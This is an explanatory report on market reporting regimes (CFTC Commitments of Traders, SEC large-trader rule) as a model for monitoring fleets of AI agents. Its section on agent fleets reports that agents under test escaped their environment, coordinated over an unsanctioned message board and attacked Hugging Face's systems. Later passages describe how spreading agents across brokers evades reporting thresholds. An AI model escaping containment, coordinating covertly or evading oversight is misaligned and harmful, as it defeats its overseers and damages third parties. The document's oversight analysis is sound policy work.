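# Aggregate activity reporting as a model for monitoring fleets of AI agents

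## What aggregate reporting is and why AI agents raise the question

Aggregate activity reporting is a form of market oversight in which participants confidentially tell an authority what they hold or trade. The authority adds up the reports by category and sometimes publishes the totals. Financial regulators have long used it to track large traders, whose combined buying or selling can move a price even when no single trade breaks a rule. AI agents raise a similar problem, because a supervisor can know the limits on every agent in a market and still not know what the agents are doing collectively.

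An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as placing orders or using websites, with little human direction at each step. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result and repeats. Customers of US retail brokers such as Robinhood can already let agents trade for them. A lot of automated trading and web traffic comes from older programs that don't use AI models, so a count of all automated activity overstates the activity of AI agents.

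An agent fleet is a set of agents that share an owner, a deployer (the firm that runs agents as a service for users), or only an underlying model. In the last case, the agents' owners may never have heard of one another. Even a fleet run by one company can be hard to count. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), only a follow-up investigation by the evaluator METR established that more than 1,200 agents had coordinated over an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had carried out the attack.

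### Two thousand small orders

Supervising one agent means checking its conduct against its limits, which doesn't measure what many agents do together. Suppose 10 million shares of a company change hands on a normal day, and two thousand people each own an agent that may trade at most 500 shares a day. One morning every agent reads the same news item and sells 500 shares of the company. Each order is small and permitted, but together the agents have sold a million shares, a tenth of the normal daily volume.

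Research on large institutional orders suggests that the price move grows roughly with the square root of the net amount traded. The move is approximately the daily volatility multiplied by √(Q/V), where Q is buying minus selling and V is the day's volume. *Co-impact* (Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues, 2018) studied a large database of such orders in US shares and found that the market reacts chiefly to the net flow of all the orders under way, without distinguishing between them. *Order flow and price formation* (2021) attributes this partly to the anonymity of trading. By this rule, the 2,000 sales have the same effect as one sale of a million shares, and the price falls by 2% × √0.1, or about 0.6%.

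The outcome depends heavily on how alike the agents are. Suppose each one buys or sells 500 shares on a coin toss:

| How the agents choose | Typical net order (shares) | Share of day's volume | Price move |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 500 | 0.005% | 0.01% |
| 2,000 agents, independent coins | 22,000 | 0.2% | 0.09% |
| 2,000 agents, correlation of 0.05 between any two | 225,000 | 2.2% | 0.3% |
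| 2,000 agents, all selling | 1,000,000 | 10% | 0.6% |

A correlation of 0.05 would be very hard to spot in the records of any two agents, yet it makes the typical imbalance ten times larger. Applying the square-root rule for institutions to thousands of tiny orders is an extrapolation. But Bucci and colleagues also found that the average price move stays above zero even as a trader's own order shrinks toward zero, which one would expect when others are trading the same way at the same time.

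Economists call it herding when many participants make the same trade or choice at about the same time. The damage depends on liquidity, which is how cheaply and quickly traders can complete a large order without moving the price. If 100 million shares changed hands each day instead of 10 million, the same million-share sale would push the price down by only 0.2%.

Whether AI agents herd in practice is unsettled. *Agentic Trading* (2026) argues that similar training data and reasoning patterns could lead agents to adopt similar strategies and then exit together, as many automatic sell orders trigger at once. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a prediction-market result that supports this concern, in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. That would correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.7 between any two of them. But *AI Agent Observability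 in Finance* (2026) describes Federal Reserve experiments in which agents herded less than human subjects and relied mostly on their own information.

Similar behavior among agents can even help. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a market and replaced traders who act at random with traders built on language models. As the models' share rose, the gap between the price and the asset's true value shrank steadily for all three model families. Agents that react alike to a real mispricing will correct it faster. Similarity causes trouble when agents share a mistake. In another simulation, cited in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, agents that read the same misleading commentary mispriced together, and the more capable models acted more alike.

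All of this comes from laboratories and simulations. One standard measure of herding compares the share of a group buying a given stock with the share expected by chance. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that applied such a measure to live trading by AI agents, and none that recorded coordination across firms in a live market.

### The four parts of a reporting regime

A full regime has an identifier, a reporting threshold, a confidential report and a published total. Many regimes lack at least one of these.

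The identifier ties activity to a controlling person, the person or firm whose decisions direct an account or agent. Without it, a trader with accounts at five brokers looks like five traders. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites as a precedent the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which collects identifying information on traders above a certain size so that it can add up their activity across accounts and brokers.

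The threshold is the size at which the duty to report begins. It spares small participants the paperwork, but it also leaves the regulator without reports of activity below it. In the example, each agent's 500 shares would fall below almost any threshold. If one person controls all 2,000 agents, the identifier links their sales into a million-share total, which that person has to report. If 2,000 strangers own the agents, nobody reports, and the price falls just as far. This seems to be the most serious problem with the financial template, because adding up activity by controlling person misses a fleet whose agents share only a model.

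The authority receives a confidential report with names attached, but the published total omits the names and groups participants by type. Totals can still reveal individual holdings. If only two traders make up a figure, each can subtract its own holding to learn the other's. A minimum-count rule addresses this by withholding any figure that covers too few participants.

Reports also differ in whether they count positions or flows. A position is what someone holds at a given moment, and a flow is what someone does over a period. An agent that buys 500 shares in the morning and sells them that afternoon has traded 1,000 shares, but an end-of-day position report shows zero. Agents that post messages or book hotels often have nothing resembling a position, in which case a report can count only flows.

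Who receives the report matters as well. A regulator that has traders' names can call them and ask questions. The public can do less with a total, but publishing it gives small participants some of the information that large ones may already have. Both kinds of report have drawbacks. Records of what a person's agents do can amount to records of that person's life. A trader who fears that others will spot a half-finished large order and trade ahead of it may trade less or trade elsewhere, which reduces liquidity for everyone.

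### How much, who, and how alike

A monitoring regime can show how much agents do, who controls them, and how similarly they behave. These are separate questions that need different data, and the answer to one can be misleading about the others.

The aggregate footprint of AI agents is how much they do as a group, such as their share of orders, holdings or posts. Measuring it requires a reliable way to mark activity as coming from agents and a figure for total activity, but not names.

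Identifying who controls the agents requires names, or at least a link to a person that an authority can follow. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could establish only around 17,000 human principals behind them, according to Reid and colleagues. With nearly 90 agents per person, anyone who saw only the number of agents would badly overestimate how many independent voices were on the site.

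Agents are hard to count. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine an assistant that spawns seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and ask whether that is one agent or eighteen. They separate "thin" identity, which ties an action to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which distinguishes one agent from another as a lasting entity with its own goals. They think law will need both. Aggregate reporting can mostly rely on thin identity, because a sale of 500 shares adds 500 to the total however many copies took part.

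Measuring how similarly agents behave requires the most data: the timing and direction of each action and, ideally, the model behind it. There is reason to measure this, since *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that almost all of the 30 prominent agents it documents run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Reid and colleagues note that on the open internet, no deployer can observe how far other people's agents rely on the same models.

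### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Much of the policy discussion starts from the 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues, which defined visibility as information about "where, why, how, and by whom" AI agents are used. It assessed three kinds of measure.

Agent identifiers are marks on an agent's output, such as a watermark on an image or a header on a request to a website. A designer has to choose which outputs carry the mark, who can read it, and whether it points to a particular agent or only shows that some agent was involved. An "agent card" can accompany the mark and describe the underlying system, the tools this copy of the system can use, and the people responsible.

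Real-time monitoring uses software, usually run by the deployer, to check activity as it happens and flag or block problems. It doesn't require stored records, which is an advantage with business customers who don't want their data logged. The paper also considers monitoring groups of agents. One agent moving money quickly may be harmless, but vast numbers doing so could crash a server or a stock. A monitor could therefore combine information from several agents and raise a flag when a collective indicator crosses a threshold.

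Activity logs are records of an agent's inputs and outputs, which deployers and providers of outside tools keep for later investigation. They can range from brief summaries to records of every action.

The paper does not call for immediate adoption of these measures. It warns that governments or deployers could use them for surveillance, and suggests giving each party the least detailed access that serves its purpose, with summary statistics as the least revealing level. It also suggests that statistics based on identifiers could inform governments and the public about agents in high-risk settings, but does not explain how to compile them.

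None of the three measures produces a total by itself. Suppose four deployers each run 500 of the 2,000 selling agents. Identifiers mark every order that reaches the exchange, but they give no total unless the exchange counts the marks. Monitoring shows each deployer its own agents' sales of 250,000 shares, but not the sales of the other three. Logs contain the full record, but it is split across four places, possibly in four formats, and nobody has a duty to combine it. To produce a total, someone has to choose the unit of count, decide whose activity to group together and collect the figures from everyone. Even then, the total would miss agents that people run on their own hardware without a deployer.

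### What followed

Later work has mostly focused on identity. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposed an ID for each running instance, roughly a single chat session, and described how someone could cheat by altering an ID in transit, forging one, or attaching a genuine ID to a different system. They recommended limited experiments. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, argued that ordinary monitoring may fail for agents that act at great speed and scale, and made visibility one of three principles for governing them. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposed three tiers of registration, ranging from a unique identifier alone to a surety bond, with legal protections to encourage voluntary registration.

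Engineers have built much of the technical infrastructure for identifying AI agents. *AI Identity* (2026) describes published agent cards that list an agent's name, skills and login requirements, and reports that the payments company Block uses a full set of software credential standards in production. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), current protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. Some firms can't yet count their own agents. Practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that firms need an internal inventory, and one described thousands of agents created without clear accountability.

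Governments have begun work on registers and identity schemes for AI agents. In June 2026, China issued its first national standard for connecting AI agents, which includes a unified identity system (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*). In the United States, the AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026 and pending in a Senate committee, would require providers of consumer agents to register with the Federal Trade Commission before their agents could use the access to large platforms that the bill guarantees. Its sponsor, Senator Mark Warner (2026), describes a registry of "trusted, secure AI agents". According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill would also require auditable records.

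Estonia's government has proposed an "agent code" in a shared register, so that authorities can check on whose behalf an agent acts. It has narrowed the plan to one agent per individual, leaving companies out for now. The economy minister, Liina Vahtras, cites users giving agents their credit card details as a reason for state regulation. Experts warn that the register could create security risks and miss its goals, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). Registers like these concern who controls an agent. One can learn little from the number of entries about how much the agents do, and a register limited to one agent per person would not cover fleets.

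For open networks, *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) calls for shared monitoring across organisations, and Reid and colleagues state that the infrastructure to monitor whole populations of agents there does not yet exist. The idea closest to an aggregate total is the agent channel, which Chan, Wei and colleagues describe in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) as a separate entrance for agents to an online service. The service would then have transaction data on agents as a group, which they suggest using to study the economic effects of heavy agent activity. They acknowledge that the data would miss every agent that uses the ordinary entrance. That could be most agents, since only seven of the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* publish stable identifiers that a website can check, one signs its web requests, and six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser.

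## Futures markets: the Commitments of Traders report

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures trading, publishes the weekly Commitments of Traders (COT) report, which shows how many contracts each type of large trader holds. The system behind the report has all four parts of a full reporting regime.

A futures contract is an agreement to trade something, such as corn or a Treasury note, at a fixed price on a later date. The buyer is "long" and gains if the price rises, while the seller is "short" and gains if it falls. Every contract has a buyer and a seller, so the total long positions in a market equal the total short positions. This total is the open interest, the number of contracts outstanding.

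### From a broker's books to the Friday table

Suppose a fund called Prairie Capital has bought corn futures through two clearing firms, which are brokers that carry customers' positions and settle their trades. At Tuesday's close, Prairie holds 300 December contracts and 100 March contracts at Firm A, and 260 December contracts at Firm B. Suppose also that the reporting level for corn is 250 contracts.

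If the trader's position at a firm reaches that level in any one expiration month, the firm must report the trader's entire position in the commodity, according to the CFTC. Firm A therefore reports 400 contracts, including the 100 for March, and Firm B reports 260.

Neither firm knows about the other's account, so the CFTC has to connect the two accounts. A firm files Form 102A to identify each account that newly becomes reportable, and the CFTC may then require a more detailed Form 40 from the trader. The forms name the people who control the trading and list any other accounts related to the reported one by ownership or control. Staff can use the forms to determine that both accounts are Prairie's and record a single position of 660 contracts.

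Staff can also check large-trader reports against a second set of records. Exchanges send the CFTC each clearing firm's total positions every day, with the firm's own trading separate from its customers'. Staff make inquiries if a firm's large traders appear to hold more than the firm's whole position, or if a firm with a very large position reports hardly any large traders. The totals can't identify a large trader, since 2,450 customer contracts might belong to one person or to hundreds.

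Each firm applies the reporting level only to the positions it carries, which leaves a gap. A trader with 200 contracts at each of five firms holds 1,000, four times the level in this example, but none of the firms has to report them. The CFTC can demand information directly from the trader, which it considers useful when someone trades through many firms, but it seldom does. Someone who spread a fleet of trading agents across several brokers could stay out of the daily reports in the same way. To close the gap, a regulator would have to add up each trader's positions across firms before applying the threshold, which means collecting data on many small accounts.

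The CFTC receives Tuesday's positions on Wednesday morning and publishes the report on Friday at 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. *Review of the Commitments of Traders Reporting Program* (2026), a comment letter from the Managed Funds Association, a hedge fund trade group, lists the steps in between: automated checks for discrepancies, calls to firms about errors, a review of how staff have classified each trader, and final approval. Foreign firms often send corrections from Thursday onward. Friday's report includes Prairie's 660 contracts in a single total for "managed money" long positions in corn.

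In the report released on December 4, 2026, speculators were net short 1,342,696 five-year Treasury futures, 49,222 more than a week earlier, according to 东方财富网's *CFTC：截至12月1日当周 投机者将CBOT5年期美国国债期货净空头头寸增加49,222手* (2026). Anyone can see the size of this position and that it grew, but not which traders hold it.

The CFTC calculates the positions of traders below the reporting threshold by subtracting all reported positions from the open interest, and lists the remainder as "nonreportable". Any position that a firm forgets to report therefore ends up in the small traders' total. This happened with soybean options in March 2014, when the CFTC warned that the nonreportable figures were too large (CFTC, *Historical Special Announcements*). A count of AI agents that treated all unlabeled activity as human would have the same bias, because every undetected agent would make the human share look bigger.

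### Sorting traders into categories

Each trader states its main business on Form 40, subject to staff review. The CFTC then publishes the positions in four versions of the report, which CFTC's *Commitments of Traders (COT) Reports Descriptions* sets out:

| Version | Markets | Categories of large trader |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy | All | Commercial; non-commercial |
| Supplemental | 13 agricultural contracts | Commercial; non-commercial; index traders |
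| Disaggregated | Physical commodities, such as grain, oil and metals | Producer/merchant/processor/user; swap dealers; managed money; other reportables |
| Traders in Financial Futures | Currencies, Treasuries, stock indexes and similar | Dealer/intermediary; asset manager/institutional; leveraged funds; other reportables |

The legacy version separates traders who use futures to manage a business risk from everyone else. A grain company that sells futures to lock in a price is classed as commercial, and a hedge fund betting on the price of grain is classed as non-commercial.

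Swap dealers made this division misleading. Suppose a pension fund bets on rising commodity prices by buying a swap from a bank, a private contract under which the bank pays the fund if prices rise. The bank buys futures to hedge that risk, so the legacy tables count it as commercial, even though the demand for those futures came from an investor's bet. The CFTC's *Disaggregated Explanatory Notes* confirm that swap dealers counted as commercial whether their customers were businesses or speculators.

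In September 2008, CFTC staff recommended giving swap dealers their own category. The disaggregated report, which began on September 4, 2009, did so and also split the non-commercial side into professional money managers and others. It started with 22 commodity markets and covered the rest by December. The CFTC still publishes the older two-way version alongside the newer ones.

The swap dealer problem could easily recur with AI agents. A deployer that trades for thousands of customers would look like one institution with an ordinary business purpose, and its total would reveal little about whether the customers were hedging, speculating or all following the same advice.

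Even the finer categories classify traders rather than individual trades. If a grain processor also speculates in corn, all of its corn positions count under "producer/merchant/processor/user". Staff don't know why a trader holds a position, and they classify firms with several businesses by their predominant activity. A category's total can also change without any trading, because staff sometimes reclassify traders. In July 2018, they moved some traders into the index category and others out of it. The positions were fairly small, but the combined effect was noticeable.

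The CFTC also kept no record of how it had classified traders in the past, so when it extended the disaggregated figures back to June 2006, it had to apply recent classifications to old positions. This makes the earliest figures the least accurate. Anyone who starts counting agents now would benefit from storing each label with its date, since firms may hand work over to agents gradually.

New kinds of trader tend to end up in "other reportables". When Bitcoin futures joined the report in December 2017, the CFTC had no forms from Bitcoin traders, so it put anyone it knew nothing about in that category by default. According to MFA, the category sometimes approaches a quarter of reportable activity in key markets. MFA wants the CFTC to separate out proprietary trading firms, family offices and retail traders. The Futures Industry Association (FIA), whose members include brokers and exchanges,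 makes a similar proposal in its letter *Review of the Commitments of Traders Reporting Program* (2026). It defines a proprietary firm mainly by whether it trades for its owners rather than outside investors. Neither letter proposes a category for automated trading.

### Concentration ratios

The category totals don't show whether a market has hundreds of mid-sized traders or is dominated by a few very large ones. The longer versions of the report show this with concentration ratios, which divide the combined position of the four or eight largest traders by the open interest. The CFTC calculates each ratio separately for long and short positions, regardless of the traders' categories.

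It also calculates each ratio in two ways. The gross ratio uses a trader's full long or short position, while the net ratio first cancels the trader's longs against its shorts. Suppose a market has an open interest of 10,000 contracts and these are the nine traders with the largest long positions:

| Trader | Long | Short | Net long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,800 | 1,700 | 100 |
| B | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |
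| C | 1,200 | 200 | 1,000 |
| D | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| E | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| F | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| G | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| H | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| I | 200 | 0 | 200 |

The four largest gross positions belong to A, B, C and D, so the gross top-four ratio is (1,800 + 1,500 + 1,200 + 900) / 10,000, or 54%. A's longs and shorts nearly cancel, so E replaces it in the top four on a net basis. The net top-four ratio is (1,500 + 1,000 + 900 + 700) / 10,000, or 41%. The top-eight ratios are 73% gross and 55% net.

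The net figure better shows who would lose money if the price fell, since A would lose very little. The gross figure matters more if A might have to close its positions quickly, because it would have to sell 1,800 contracts and buy back 1,700.

Both ratios measure concentration of control. If traders B, C, D and E handed their decisions to agents running on the same model, the net ratio would stay at 41%, even though one flaw in that model could affect all four. Calculating a ratio for the largest model families would require the name of the model used for each account, and the CFTC's description of its forms doesn't list that information.

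### Keeping traders anonymous

Section 8 of the Commodity Exchange Act prohibits the CFTC from publicly disclosing any person's positions, transactions or trade secrets, with limited exceptions. The CFTC also doesn't reveal which category a trader belongs to. Its main safeguard is to omit a whole market from the report unless at least 20 traders hold positions at or above the reporting level.

The rule for categories is much weaker. When a category has fewer than four traders, the CFTC hides the number of traders but still publishes the size of their positions. One question in the CFTC's FAQ is about an ethane market where money managers held 5,762 long contracts but the table showed no traders on that side. Most likely, no more than three firms held the entire position. A competitor who knew which firms traded ethane could probably guess whose it was.

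MFA proposes merging any category with fewer than four traders into "other reportables", which would hide the category's positions as well as its number of traders. Reports on small markets would lose some detail, and a single trader entering or leaving could make a category appear or disappear from one week to the next. FIA would keep the existing rule and apply it to the new subcategories.

The CFTC's related monthly report on banks' futures positions covers only markets with at least five banks. According to the CFTC's *Explanatory Notes*, if either the US or the foreign group has fewer than four banks, the CFTC omits both groups' counts and gives only the total. If it omitted only the smaller count, readers could work it out by subtracting the other from the total.

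### The 2026 argument over publishing faster

The report used to come out less often and after a longer delay. When it began in 1962, it covered 13 agricultural commodities and was published once a month, on the 11th or 12th of the following month. According to the CFTC's *Commitments of Traders*, it became twice-monthly in 1990, every two weeks in 1992 and weekly in 2000. The delay fell to six business days in 1990 and three in 1992.

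On April 30, 2026, the CFTC asked whether it should publish the report more often and change its contents, according to Mondo Visione's *CFTC Seeks Public Comment Relating To Commitments Of Traders Reports* (2026). The request appeared in the Federal Register on May 5 (91 Fed. Reg. 24,207), with comments due by June 4.

MFA opposed faster publication until the CFTC could show that it was safe. Its main concern was that readers could work out which traders held which positions. Suppose a category contains three funds and its total rises by 2,000 contracts. If the figures are a week apart, that change combines five days of trading by all three funds. If they are two days apart, it may be one fund's purchase, and a reader who has heard that a certain fund was buying on Tuesday can estimate how many contracts it bought. MFA argued that repeated observations like this could let outsiders reconstruct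 a manager's strategy.

MFA also warned of copycat trading, in which others imitate a large trader's position or trade against it before it is complete. A Friday afternoon release comes when the futures markets are nearly closed, so everyone has the weekend to study it. A midweek release would let fast traders act on the report before others had studied it. MFA says in its letter that the CFTC has recognized that more specific and timely information can increase volatility, but the source in the footnote is a comment by ISDA, the swaps industry's trade group, which the CFTC summarized in 2006 and which is weaker support than a finding by the CFTC.

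The concern about errors is better supported. In September 2018 the CFTC published wrong concentration ratios in the legacy report and corrected them five days later. In October 2019 it had to add significant positions to its figures for corn, soybeans and three other markets because of a reporting firm's mistake. Both errors got through despite the three days allowed for checking.

By contrast, two agricultural business groups, the National Grain and Feed Association (NGFA) and the National Council of Farmer Cooperatives (NCFC), asked for a second weekly report and a shorter delay, because markets can shift between Tuesday and Friday. In their joint letter, NGFA and NCFC (2026) denied that this would endanger anonymity and argued that more detailed data could also be safe if structured correctly. FIA took a middle position and wanted the CFTC to first split up "other reportables", then shorten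 the delay to two days, and only then publish twice a week. It also asked the CFTC to avoid changes close to July 26, 2027, when firms must comply with new rules for large-trader reports.

Neither side offered measurements. MFA gave no example of a reader identifying a fund from the tables, and the farm groups did not test their claim that nobody would. Each side's view was predictable from its interests, since MFA's members would have their positions exposed sooner and the farm groups' members would get to see them.

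The CFTC sided largely with the farm groups. On October 27, 2026, it announced that it would publish the report twice a week by the end of the year. Newsroom America's *CFTC to Double Commitments of Traders Report Frequency by End of 2026* (2026) notes that it gave no exact start date. The reports will come out on Wednesdays and Fridays from December, with a delay of two days instead of three, according to 东方财富网's *CFTC宣布重大调整* (2026). CFTC Chairman Michael Selig credited the agricultural sector with the idea. If the two-day delay applies to both releases, they will cover Monday's and Wednesday's positions. The change had not taken effect by Friday, December 4, when the release still used Tuesday's figures.

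MFA had wanted the CFTC to show it could handle a shorter weekly cycle before adding a second report. The announced plan makes both changes at once, so if errors increase, it will be hard to tell which change caused the increase.

### Whether publication moves prices

In many futures markets, speculators' positions and prices tend to move together. This doesn't show that the report has any effect. Speculators may have good information, follow trends, or earn a premium for taking on hedgers' risk, all of which could happen without the report.

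A better test measures how prices move when the report is published. Schwarz, in *Are Speculators Informed?*, used high-frequency prices for stock index futures in short windows around the releases. The positions are already several days old by then, so a price jump within minutes of the release is probably a response to the news of those positions and not to the trades themselves. Schwarz found that the news was informative to other investors, which supports the view that speculators know something other investors don't. If so, publication makes prices more accurate by spreading that knowledge, but it hurts the speculators who paid to acquire it.

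Dreesmann, Herberger and Charifzadeh (2023), in *The Commitment of Traders report as a trading signal?*, tested whether traders could profit from the published figures by comparing a strategy that bets on short-term price reversals with holding the S&P 500, which had a Sharpe ratio (excess return per unit of volatility) of 1.07. The version that only bought futures produced significant results in six markets, but this is modest evidence because anyone who tries a strategy in many markets should expect a few successes by luck. Even a profitable signal would show that prices hadn't fully absorbed the report, not that the report had moved them.

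The weeks when the CFTC couldn't publish offer another way to find out. There have been three long interruptions in recent years:

- During the government shutdown of December 2018 and January 2019, the CFTC suspended the report.
- In February 2023, a cyberattack on ION, a company that supplies software to clearing firms, kept some of them from sending accurate data. The report due on February 3 came out three weeks late, and the CFTC cleared the backlog on March 21.
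- In the autumn of 2025, a 43-day shutdown stopped publication again. Positions from September 30, due on October 3, appeared on November 19.

The 2025 shutdown comes closest to an experiment on the effect of publishing the totals, because publication stopped while traders' duties stayed the same. Clearing firms kept filing their confidential daily reports throughout, according to the news service MNI. A researcher could compare prices at 3:30 on Fridays with and without a release, or compare volatility in markets that the report covers with volatility in similar markets that it doesn't. No published study seems to have done either.

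Such a study would have to account for everything else that stopped at the same time. The 2019 shutdown also delayed the Department of Agriculture's crop and grain-stock reports, which came out on February 8, a month late. Goyal and Adjemian (2020) examined that gap by comparing the volatility implied by corn options around the missed release date with its usual pattern in January. Any change in corn prices that winter could have come from the missing crop data as easily as from the missing position data. The ION attack did not affect the government's other reports, but it disrupted the trading firms. Studying Treasury or stock index futures in 2025 would avoid the crop problem, but not the loss of official economic statistics.

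The available evidence is testimony and one episode. Pro Farmer's *From net short to massive longs* describes how money managers moved from betting against soybeans to a net long position of 229,625 contracts while the report was suspended. Farmers and grain traders learned of this only afterward. Some would surely have acted differently if they had known, but nobody can say whether publication would have restrained the rally or fed it. Oil traders missed the data too. Energy Connects' *Oil Traders Adrift Without Positioning Data Amid Shutdown* reports that retail investors and major trading houses have come to rely on the figures.

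The catch-up afterward also happened to test the new schedule. From November 2025 into January 2026, the CFTC mostly published two reports a week, as a timetable from Mondo Visione shows, so its staff can evidently produce them at that pace. But the first of those figures were seven weeks old, so the episode provides little evidence of how markets will react to positions from two days earlier.

### Agents with and without positions

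Much of this system could cover AI agents that trade futures for large accounts. The CFTC already uses Form 40 to ask who controls an account's trading, and it could add a question about whether AI agents make most of the decisions. It could then publish an "agent-directed" line without requiring anything new from clearing firms, and traders' names would stay as confidential as they are now. The main weakness would be that the CFTC asks for a new form only about every two years, so a fund that switched to agents a week after filing could stay in the wrong category for nearly two years.

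If agents were slowly building the same position over several weeks, a table two or three days old would still show it in time for regulators and other traders to respond. It would not help with a sell-off that starts and finishes in one morning. The confidential daily reports arrive sooner, but they would also be too late for that because they describe the market after the close.

Small customers' agents are harder to cover because their accounts would fall below the reporting level and be counted only in the nonreportable remainder. Lowering the level enough to include them would also mean collecting the names and addresses of a great many people who trade without agents.

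The biggest obstacle is that the report counts positions, so it omits contracts that agents buy and sell within the day. Fast human and algorithmic traders already create this gap, which is why NGFA and NCFC asked the CFTC to add the volume of positions opened and closed within a day. The CFTC has published something similar before, in its Net Position Changes data, which showed how much trading led to a change in a trader's position from one day to the next.

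Agents outside financial markets usually have no positions to count, and the CFTC's cross-check would also be hard to reproduce for them. The cross-check works because clearing firms and exchanges keep separate records of the same contracts. A deployer and a website operator could similarly compare their counts of an agent's bookings, but only if the operator could tell which bookings came from agents.

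## US stock markets: identification numbers for large traders

The Commitments of Traders report counts only positions, so it misses futures traders who close theirs out by the end of each day. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, has a rule based on how much someone trades instead. Rule 13h-1 requires anyone who trades enough stock to register for an identification number, which brokers must attach to the trader's accounts. The SEC can then ask brokers for records of everything the trader bought and sold.

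Congress authorized such a system in 1990 because the SEC had struggled to explain the market falls of October 1987 and October 1989. The SEC proposed versions in 1991 and 1994 but adopted neither. It tried again in April 2010, a few weeks before the "flash crash" of May 6, when many US stocks plunged and recovered extremely quickly. At the time, the SEC collected trading records from brokers through its Electronic Blue Sheets system. The records didn't show when each trade happened and didn't consistently identify traders who used several brokers. According to the SEC's *Large Trader Reporting* (2011), which adopted the rule, staff could sometimes infer the order of trades from their prices, but this was slow and unreliable.

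### From the threshold to the number

A person or firm becomes a "large trader" by reaching any one of four levels:

| Period | Shares traded | Value traded |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 2 million | $20 million |
| One calendar month | 20 million | $200 million |

The levels apply to all of a trader's activity in exchange-listed stocks and options combined, and purchases and sales don't cancel out. A fund that buys $10 million of stock in the morning and sells it in the afternoon has traded $20 million, so it has to register even though it holds nothing at the close. A fund that trades $10 million a day stays below the daily level but exceeds the monthly one, because its trades total $210 million over 21 trading days.

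Options count toward the share levels by the number of shares they cover, but toward the dollar levels by their premium, the price paid for the option itself. In an example from the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Large Trader Reporting* (2017), a trader buys 200 contracts covering 100 shares each, at a premium of $15 per share. This adds 20,000 shares to the trader's share total and $300,000 to the dollar total.

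The levels haven't changed since 2011, although the market has grown a lot. In February 2026, Khan's *Petition for Rulemaking to Modernize the Identifying Activity Level Thresholds* asked the SEC to double them and then adjust them regularly. Khan, an individual investor, estimates that daily volume rose from 7.8 billion shares to 19.4 billion. If so, 2 million shares went from 0.026% of a day's volume to 0.010%, and the rule now covers traders who are smaller relative to the market. The petition's dollar figures are less credible, because they imply that the average share traded in 2011 cost less than $4.

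After reaching a level, a trader normally has 10 days to file Form 13H, which is still in use. The SEC changed the online version in October 2025 to make the list of brokers easier to edit, according to the Federal Register (2026). The form asks for:

- the trader's types of business and a general description of its trading strategies
- an organization chart, including any affiliates that make trading decisions
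- every broker where the trader or one of those affiliates has an account.

The SEC then issues a number. The trader must give it to all of its brokers and tell them which accounts it covers. It must also update the form every year, and after any quarter in which the information changed. A trader that stays below all four levels for a full calendar year can file for inactive status.

Brokers keep the number on file with the account and record the time of each trade. They must have these records ready by the next morning and send them to the SEC on request. The SEC expected to make about 100 requests a year to each broker. The records are useful for reconstructing a crash afterward, but the rule doesn't give the SEC a running total of large traders' trading or provide for a published total like the CFTC's.

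### Why activity counts at the parent company

The rule applies to anyone with "investment discretion" over an account, which means anyone who has the authority to choose its trades or who actually chooses them, even if someone else is responsible for the choices. An employee's decisions count as the employer's. If a pension fund hires an outside manager to pick stocks, the manager has discretion, not the pensioners. Workers who choose their own investments within a company retirement plan have discretion over them, but the trustee who carries out their instructions doesn't.

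The SEC then adds up trading across all companies under the same control. Otherwise, a firm trading $60 million a day could set up four subsidiaries that trade $15 million each and keep all of them below the daily level. The SEC presumes that anyone with 25% of a company's voting shares controls it. The rule also forbids splitting up accounts to avoid registration. Any reporting threshold needs a ban like this, because a trader could otherwise get under it by opening more accounts.

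Several firms objected to registering at the parent level. They argued that a parent company often has little to do with its subsidiaries' trading, and that lumping together independent trading desks could make it harder to spot manipulation by one of them. The SEC responded by letting large traders add a four-digit suffix to their number for each division, as in 12345678-0001. It encouraged suffixes but didn't require them.

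If a bank has both human traders and AI agents, all of their trades can carry the same number and suffix, so the SEC would see the bank's total but not the agents' share. Requiring a separate suffix for accounts that agents control would fix this at little cost, at least where agents and people don't trade from the same account.

### Forty agents at four brokers

Suppose a firm called Lakeshore Capital runs 40 trading agents, each with its own account, and spreads them evenly across four brokers. Every day, each agent buys $300,000 of stock in the morning and sells it before the close.

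| | Traded in a day | Traded in a 21-day month | Large enough to register? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | $0.6 million | $12.6 million | No |
| Ten agents at one broker | $6 million | $126 million | No |
| All 40 agents | $24 million | $504 million | Yes |

Lakeshore has discretion over all 40 accounts, so it has to add their trades together and register on its first day of trading at this level. It gives its number to the four brokers, and each broker attaches the number to ten accounts. If the market crashes a month later, the SEC can request all trades under that number and sort them by time. It could see, for example, whether the 40 agents started selling before the crash or in response to it.

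A futures trader who spreads accounts across several firms can stay out of the CFTC's daily reports. Rule 13h-1 avoids this gap in the stock market by making each trader add up its own trading across firms, but this depends on the trader knowing about the rule and being honest.

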